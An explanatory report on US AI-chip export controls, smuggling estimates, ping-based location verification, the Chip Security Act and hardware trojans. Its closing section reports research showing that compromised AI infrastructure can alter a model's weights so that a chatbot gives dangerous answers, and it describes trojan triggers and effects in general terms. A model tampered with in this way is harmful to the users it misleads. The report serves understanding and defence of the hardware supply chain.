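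A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of several unlinked sites. These chips would be little help in training one large model, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly, but the company could use them to answer many users' requests with a finished model.

An operator that bought accelerators for local users also needs its own licence if it later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. The rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

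Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue serving them without one may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS's claims in the rule about whether some earlier rentals were legal are contestable, so operators may have to worry about past contracts too.

The remote-access requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS says these systems don't pose the same security threat. Operators may find the exemption hard to apply because the accelerators that run a recommender system can also train a language model.

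A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not apply to this requirement. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting duties. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

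The rule also affects chip designers who want to use a foreign foundry. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging firms have had to assume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in April that they could, for example, rely on an approved designer or packaging firm. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that assumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore that designs its own accelerator could therefore have trouble getting it made at TSMC.

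### What changes for buyers in the five countries

A Malaysian hospital that wants its own accelerators may now have to wait for the US government to decide on an export licence, even if the hospital has no Chinese customers. It could instead rent from an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, because that company is exempt. The rule gives American providers an advantage over local ones and pushes smaller users towards renting.

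Most of the early evidence of economic damage comes from Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

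Lenders reacted before BIS released the rule. Bankers quoted in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped by 13 November. On 17 November, the Malaysian data-centre stock MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026).

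These early reactions may overstate the lasting damage. A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors hadn't left but had become more selective, and that projects relying on Chinese customers would struggle most. The gloomiest forecast, that up to half of South-East Asia's signed future capacity might never open, came from one unnamed former project manager. The same person said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity for Chinese demand that was expected but not confirmed, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. Data centres that mainly serve online shops and social media may lose little.

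Malaysia's government has told operators to comply, but it has set limits on what it will accept. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would not agree to any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He would accept a US requirement that American companies export their Malaysian-made chips only to the United States. That requirement would apply to chips leaving Malaysia, unlike the November rule, which restricts chips coming in.

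### How China has responded

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The government could use its existing export licences for gallium, germanium and rare earths to retaliate.

China has also limited its own companies' purchases of American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. That September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November 2025 the government reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. Even with an American licence, a Chinese buyer may therefore also need its own government's approval.

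These limits reserve part of the market for Chinese makers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which joins two logic dies, has a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three quarters of the H100's. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and provides more total compute than a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwells, but it uses about four times as much power.

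Huawei's main difficulty is making enough chips. Its foundry, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines and has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and causes more defects. HBM is also scarce because the United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024. A senior American export official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports in September 2025 put its target for 2026 at about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs.

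Measured by TPP, 600,000 of these chips would equal about 455,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if Huawei met the target, its main product would supply about a quarter of the compute OpenAI was already using. This comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, chips that Chinese companies already owned, and compute they rented abroad.

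### The case for the controls

Supporters point out that training advanced AI takes thousands of accelerators and that the United States and its allies control the technology for making the best ones. BIS argues that China could use advanced models for cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons design. It also sees the November rule as a logical extension of the older controls, because a rented chip can train the same model as an imported one.

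The best evidence that the controls affect Chinese developers is their own testimony. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money. Huawei's plans also suggest that China's chipmakers can't yet replace the missing imports with better chips. The Ascend 950 that Huawei announced for 2026 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, lower than the 910C's and about half the H100's.

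The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls failed mainly where the government acted too late. Huawei obtained a large stock of logic dies from TSMC before tighter checks on foundries began. Plans to restrict HBM leaked nearly six months before the rule, which gave Huawei time to store a year's supply. In 2023, when companies asked for longer notice of new rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

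These examples show that controls can limit supply, but they don't show how much the controls have slowed China's armed forces. A military user may need far fewer chips than a leading AI company and could get priority over commercial buyers. BIS lists dangerous uses but doesn't estimate how long the controls have delayed any of them. There is therefore stronger evidence that the controls have slowed China's largest training projects than that they have affected its military.

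### The case against them

American companies have lost sales. Besides the $4.5 billion charge on the H20, Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of the chips in the same quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced accelerator market had fallen from 95% to zero.

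The shortage has made these losses less damaging. When HBM and packaging limit the number of accelerators, Nvidia can often sell a chip meant for China to another buyer, or use its parts in a different product. The lost sales would do more damage in a glut, when Nvidia would have spare chips and Chinese customers might have switched suppliers permanently.

Critics also expect the controls to strengthen Chinese rivals. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Huawei's sales and China's restrictions on foreign chips fit that prediction. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and the H20 dispute showed that its government may discourage the use of American chips even when Washington allows their sale. Relaxing the controls might therefore win back fewer customers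 than Nvidia hopes, although Huawei would lose a potential customer each time a Chinese developer stayed with Nvidia's software.

DeepSeek trained a strong model on a small cluster of H800s, which were almost as good as H100s and were legal when Nvidia sold them because of a gap in the 2022 rule. Critics of export controls often cite DeepSeek, but it is better evidence of that gap than of what a developer can do without advanced chips.

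The burden on third countries is the best-supported objection for anyone concerned with secure access. Within two years, a data-centre company in Malaysia faced planned limits on its purchases, then their cancellation, and then a licence requirement that took effect three days after BIS released it. A data centre takes years to plan and pay for, so lenders have to account for future changes as well as the current rule. Complex rules can also stop lawful sales. After the 2022 rule, one company told BIS that small firms might "over-comply" by refusing legitimate customers. BIS disagreed that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it simplified parts of it in 2023.

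Supporters reply that these countries benefited from a gap in the controls and that BIS can still approve honest buyers. This reply is stronger if BIS grants licences quickly, but the rule is too new for reliable figures on how long approval takes.

Third countries must also help enforce the rule. The United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or require more licences for them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that officials were struggling to comply because they lacked proper records of who buys the chips (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). He has asked Washington for the importers' names.

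## Smuggled chips and checks on where chips are

An export licence covers a sale to a particular user, but the chip can be moved after delivery. Diversion means moving a chip to a user or place that its licence or the law forbids. It weakens export controls, and it also hurts lawful buyers because governments and manufacturers respond by restricting whole regions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites a press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't ship servers already on order. Suppliers would have less reason to cut off a buyer that could prove its chips had stayed where they were allowed to be.

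### The usual smuggling route

Most diversion starts with a lawful export. A distributor or shell company (a firm that exists mainly on paper) in a country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The exporter may see only the paperwork for the first part of the journey, and BIS has few staff to check the rest.

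In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. They allege that a South-East Asian company bought the servers from an American manufacturer as a front for customers in China, that workers repacked servers in unmarked boxes before sending them on, and that the group set out thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. The $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought, so it is an upper limit on the value of the servers sent to China through the company.

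Countries other than China also get smuggled chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, calls diversion "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. The available estimates use very different methods.

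The Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months, as Transformer reported in 2025. Such counts work best as minimums, because journalists can only count the deals they can document.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It based the estimate on reported cases and other indirect evidence. The range is wide because there is little direct evidence.

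SemiAnalysis gives the highest figure and says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so the number of chips depends on the chip model. An eight-GPU server draws up to about 10 kilowatts with H100s and 14 kilowatts with B200s. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s. The B200s would provide as much compute as 1.9 million H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

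Much of the evidence for this figure is private, but Nanos and colleagues also draw on public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the product, so a server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan.

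The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues also look at prices. The servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary servers but normal for a machine with eight advanced GPUs. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value of this trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

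$11 billion would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, with 220,000 GPUs that would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The public statistics therefore support only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. Some of the rest could have arrived in earlier years or by other routes, and SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. Outsiders can't check this without the private data. SemiAnalysis sells that data to subscribers, so it benefits commercially from interest in the subject.

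Lawful trade could also explain some of the gap. China would record H200s that arrive under an American licence as Taiwanese, while Taiwan would record them as shipped to the United States, where laboratories test them before they go on to China. But this wouldn't explain expensive servers arriving from Malaysia, so the price evidence is stronger than the 75-fold gap.

The number of smuggled chips seems likely to be in the hundreds of thousands. The estimate for 2026, based on trade statistics, is of the same order of magnitude as the think tank's median estimate for 2024, though their methods have little in common. The case for a million or more rests mainly on SemiAnalysis' private data.

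In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly because of evidence that chips were going from there to DeepSeek in China. Nvidia still disputed at the time that diversion happened at all. Later that year, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Transformer.

Huang changed his position under oath on 3 December 2026, telling the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia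 chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

### Measuring distance with a ping

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Satellite positioning is a poor choice for data centres because the signals are too weak to get through the walls and smugglers can easily fake them. Most proposals instead rely on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, or "ping", from a computer at a known place. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that this method is harder to fake than satellite positioning and, though much less precise, still precise enough to enforce export controls.

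A check has five steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server creates a large random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. The signature proves that the holder of the key received this particular number, without revealing the key.
3. The chip returns the signature, and the server records how long the reply took.
4. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip.
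5. The server converts the reply time into a maximum distance. Other landmark servers can repeat the check, and the chip must lie within the limit from every one of them.

The challenge has to be random and new each time. Otherwise the owner could collect signatures in advance, leave them on a computer in the permitted country and move the chip.

The maximum distance follows from the speed of light:

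d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres a second) and t is the reply time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away.

Light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a 10-millisecond reply over fibre means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. But an enforcement agency would be safer using the 1,500-kilometre limit, since a smuggler might use radio links, whose signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

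Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be just across the border in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A correctly signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. The check is harder in northern Vietnam because Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out China.

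The owner of a diverted chip can delay its reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The chip could look nearer only if the signal travelled faster than light. Routing the challenge through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help, because the signal still has to travel to the chip in China and back.

Network congestion or a cable fault can also delay a reply, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip. The server can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, which filters out most random delays. If every reply is slow or none arrives, somebody has to investigate.

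Each millisecond the chip takes to sign the number also adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance. The server could subtract a standard signing time, but a smuggler who sped up the signing could then make the chip appear closer than it is.

### Decoys and GPU fingerprints

The check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If smugglers copied the key to a cheap computer in Malaysia, that computer would answer every challenge quickly and with a valid signature while the accelerator ran in Shanghai.

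Nvidia's GPUs already contain suitable keys, which the company uses to protect customers' data. But *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia didn't design this system to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. A well-equipped laboratory might extract a key with a focused ion beam, which cuts into a chip at microscopic scale, or with a laser scanning microscope. Doing this for every smuggled chip could be expensive, but the cost would probably fall with practice.

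Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips, instead of by a key. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the values it reads, which show the order in which the units reached the counter. This order differs between GPUs, so it serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so an old answer doesn't work for a new challenge.

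The experiment used 24 H200s rented through a cloud service. Each GPU ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the reference and two as the test. Each test run was then matched to the most similar reference among all 24 GPUs.

The program identified the right GPU in 98.8% of single test runs. When Tee and Happel took the better match from two runs, it made no errors, but with so few chips, this result is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%. At the single-run error rate of 1.2%, checking 100,000 chips once a week would produce about 1,200 wrong results a week. A larger fleet would also contain more chips with similar fingerprints, and Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip to stay accurate.

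Timing is a bigger problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the distance calculation depends on milliseconds. If a smuggler made the program run 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide up to 4,350 kilometres, more than enough to hide a move from Malaysia to China. Tee and Happel warn that an attacker could gain this time by optimising the program or overclocking the chip (running it above its normal speed). They didn't test such an attack, or check whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and changes in temperature.

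The manufacturer would also have to record fingerprints before selling each chip. Checking a chip weekly for five years requires 260 seeds, and eight reference runs per seed would take about 1.7 hours in total. That is practical for a new accelerator, but it doesn't help with the millions already sold. Fingerprinting is therefore a promising second check on a chip's identity, but a key that signs quickly is still better for measuring distance.

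### Sending an inspector

An inspector can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with sales records and see whether the machines work. Inspections require no new software and don't depend on a secret key. They can also reveal a decoy that answers pings correctly.

Inspectors don't need to check every machine if they choose at random. Suppose a site should have 1,000 servers and 10% are missing or fake. A random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing or fake server (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% are missing or fake, the chance falls to 26%. A sample of this size is therefore good at finding a site that has diverted much of its stock, but it can easily miss a small theft.

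The inspector also has to arrive without much warning and switch the machines on. In the March 2026 case, the alleged dummy servers would have looked right but couldn't have run a test program. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner with enough warning could move the evidence. Surprise visits are difficult abroad because US officials usually need the host country's cooperation.

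US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a smuggling route, but a tracker in the packaging or server cannot show where a chip is once someone has removed it.

The CSET study compares these approaches with pings, video inspections, inventory software and mail-in inspections, where the owner sends chips to an examiner. It assesses each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and finds pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings are more cost-effective in the long term because they can cover more chips without a matching increase in staff. CSET recommends using pings for routine checks and sending inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

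Someone also has to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. CSET recommends giving this job to a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or an independent organisation. It also wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, because a chip designer policing its own customers would have a conflict of interest. BIS would let companies choose their own method during a trial period, and could then require whichever worked best.

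CSET concludes that location verification would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, and calls the cost of doing it "feasible but non-trivial". But it warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Location checks also can't identify who is using a chip, so a GPU in Singapore could pass every check while a Chinese company rents it.

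### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a condition of exporting AI chips from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of House members introduced versions in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The June 2026 version, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require each exported AI chip for data centres to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. The Commerce Secretary could accept any of the following:

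- regular on-site audits or stock counts
- regular written confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable
- ping-based location verification
- another method, or a combination, that gives significant confidence.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Malaysia might only have to confirm its stock of chips in writing, while a little-known local company might have to install ping software.

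The table shows the June deadlines, with the dates that would apply if the President signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline after signing | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms and costs | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and start of the requirement | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First report on stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
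| Possible requirement for stronger mechanisms | 2 years after that assessment | About the end of 2030 |

Rehman, who reports having no legal background, criticises these deadlines as too long. The original 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the main requirement. The reporting duty has also become weaker. In the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was in a permitted place. In June this became optional. Without reports of failed checks, the system would produce far fewer of the leads that CSET sees as its main benefit.

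The June text doesn't direct the Secretary to demand physical changes to chips or features that restrict how they work, such as a kill switch (which turns a chip off remotely) or geofencing (which stops it working outside a set area). The Act's requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States. The Secretary may also waive them if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and several other tests are met, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

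In July, Senate leaders put the Act and two other chip bills into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would push allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, agreed on the day of Huang's hearing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the final push to criticism of Huang from both parties.

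The House defence bill published on 8 December includes all three chip bills, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

### Feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

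Foster has an interest in the Act's success, but technical evidence also indicates that the basic method works. Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated it on H100s, using ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks. The chips already contain keys, so owners would need a firmware update rather than new hardware. IAPS estimates that such a system could be ready in as little as six months. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also describes several checks that governments could introduce within about a year.

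A successful demonstration doesn't show that the system would work in every data centre. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit inside complicated systems run by several companies. The ping method avoids part of this objection because it doesn't need to track chips continuously. But the chips must be able to reach an outside server, and some laboratories, hospitals and government sites keep their machines off the internet for security. Those sites would need inspections or written confirmation instead.

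The published cost estimates are low. IAPS expects the firmware update to cost less than $1 million and the system to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is about 0.1% of the $11 billion in suspicious trade that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2026. The cost estimates don't include the work of installing the update at thousands of sites and investigating chips that don't respond.

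The official estimate also covers only part of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS will need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It puts the cost of the Act's new obligations for private companies below $214 million a year. That figure excludes the cost of the security mechanisms, because the office doesn't count conditions for getting an export licence as new obligations. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether the requirements are burdensome, as the industry complains.

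Ten new employees may not be enough to investigate failed checks. If BIS received reports on one million exported accelerators, and 0.1% failed their check in a given week, it would have 1,000 cases to examine, or 100 for each new employee. Many would turn out to be repairs or network faults. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. Ping checks seem unlikely to replace that enforcement, because they would give BIS more leads to investigate.

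### The backdoor dispute

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over a suspected backdoor in the H20, meaning a hidden way into the chip that bypasses its normal security. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips but published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that building them in would be a mistake. The company has resisted endorsing the Act, and Transformer attributes this to a fear of losing foreign customers' trust.

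In a location ping, the chip signs a random number and sends back the signature. This gives the server no access to the user's data or control over the machine, so it requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Supporters of the Act emphasise this difference. A foreign buyer still can't easily confirm that a firmware update does nothing else, but that is already true of every other update from the manufacturer.

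The new software could also contain mistakes that attackers exploit. Opponents point to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government kept copies of each device's key so that it could decrypt communications when it had legal authority. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block this access while still using the encryption, and the government later abandoned the project.

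Supporters reply that the Clipper chip let the government read private messages, while a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. This answers the strongest privacy objection, but Blaze found a flaw in the mechanism the government relied on for access, and smugglers would have a strong incentive to look for similar flaws in location software. The June text would require the Secretary to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity in any stronger mechanisms, and to study whether they could create new vulnerabilities.

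Supporters also say that companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only when they had credible evidence of a problem. But the June text would allow the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and a foreign hospital or defence ministry might reasonably object to being in it. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it would help with enforcement and could later help to verify international agreements on AI.

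Opponents expect such worries to push buyers towards Huawei, which could leave the United States with less influence over who has advanced chips. Beijing has its own reasons to encourage this distrust. In July 2026 it denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Buyers who dislike the checks have few alternatives while Huawei's output stays small, but this could change within the lifetime of a data centre.

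Buyers in countries that face export limits could also benefit from the checks. The June text would require the Secretary's first report to include any recommendations for loosening the rules on where companies may send chips with approved mechanisms. If BIS loosened the rules, a Malaysian hospital that agreed to regular pings might get its chips more easily, but the text doesn't oblige BIS to act on the recommendations.

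## Altered and counterfeit hardware

A location check can confirm that a chip is in the right country, but not that its circuits match its design. The chip may contain a hardware trojan, which is a hidden malicious change to the circuits, or it may be counterfeit. US defence purchasing rules, quoted by I-Connect007, define a counterfeit as an unauthorised copy, substitute or alteration that someone has knowingly mislabelled. Counterfeiters usually want money, and the buyer often notices the fraud when the part fails, whereas someone who plants a trojan wants the chip to keep working normally.

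### Where someone could alter a chip

| Point in the chain | Access an attacker needs | What the change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bought-in design blocks | A job at the supplier, or a way into its files | Plant a trojan in every chip that uses the block |
| Design software | Control of the program, at its maker or on the designer's computers | Add circuits while the program turns a design into a layout |
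| Fab | The layout files, or the masks that carry the circuit pattern | Swap or add logic in every chip printed from them |
| Packaging | The packaging line, or the plans for the interposer | Replace a die, or tap the connections between logic and memory |
| Board assembly | The board's plans, or the assembly line | Add a small component or load altered firmware |
| Shipping | The crate, for a few hours | Alter the board or firmware of one chosen customer |
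| Resale | The machine, for as long as the seller has it | Relabel an older chip, fit worn parts or alter firmware |

Changes made early in the supply chain reach many chips. They require rare access and skill, but perhaps not many people. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that a single foundry employee with access to the layout files could make a change that normal production would copy into the chips. An outsider could do the same by intercepting the files on their way to the foundry.

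An attacker who alters hardware late in the supply chain reaches few chips but can choose the victim. Documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden show that US spy agencies favoured altering equipment in transit, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in Firmware Security's *Bloomberg* (2018). Resale gives an attacker even more time to make changes. Notebookcheck reports that one repair specialist set up a separate company in late 2024 to refurbish AI GPUs, including models that the United States bars from China. Most such work is presumably honest, but the next owner can't easily tell what the repairer changed.

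### Triggers and effects

Most trojan designs have a trigger and an effect. The trigger detects a condition, such as a particular number arriving in the data or a counter reaching a certain value. The circuit then produces the effect, which might be to leak a secret key, skip a security check, corrupt results or shut the chip down.

A trojan with a rare trigger is hard to find through ordinary testing. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. In an AI accelerator, the trojan's effect could also be hard to notice, because a model that gives slightly worse answers may just look badly trained.

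Some trojans need no trigger. Dorschel and colleagues designed one for Ibex, a small open-source processor, by replacing a few of its standard cells, the ready-made blocks of logic that design software assembles into a chip. The change needed no new wiring. Two replacements in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could have read passwords or keys from protected memory.

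The altered processor was never manufactured. Because the trojan is always active, a test that tries to read protected memory without permission would expose it. A version with a trigger would be harder to find, but it would require replacing many more cells.

### Evidence of real attacks

Academic researchers have shown that hardware trojans are possible by designing many of them. Parvin, Goli and Sill Torres (2023), for example, proposed several that an untrusted manufacturer could add to a finished 28-nanometre processor layout. These designs are not evidence that anyone has secretly added a trojan to a commercial chip.

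Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a trojan in an AI accelerator, and China published no evidence for its suspicions about the H20. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because few buyers have the equipment to detect a trojan and a government that found one might keep it secret.

Attackers may also have easier options than changing the silicon. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and Nvidia demonstrated how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that compromising any one component could let an attacker change the model's weights. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that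 a chatbot on the affected machine could then give users dangerous answers. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, but Nvidia had little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in systems built around its own chips.

### The Supermicro dispute

Bloomberg Businessweek made the most famous allegation of hardware tampering in October 2018. It reported that Chinese spies had gained a way into about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, by putting tiny chips on server motherboards from the American company Supermicro.

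The denials were unusually specific. Amazon said it had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Apple told Congress that its security tools constantly scan for the kind of outgoing traffic Bloomberg described and that "nothing was ever found", according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). Supermicro also hired an outside firm, Nardello & Co, which found no malicious hardware (Menn (2018), *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*).

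Bloomberg published a longer account in February 2021, citing 14 former law-enforcement and intelligence officials who said that US authorities had been examining Supermicro's products for years and that the FBI had opened an investigation around 2012. According to Data Center Dynamics, the account also alleged that the Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending data to China in 2010. In its denial, Supermicro (2021) quoted the National Security Agency's reply that it "cannot confirm that this incident" ever occurred.

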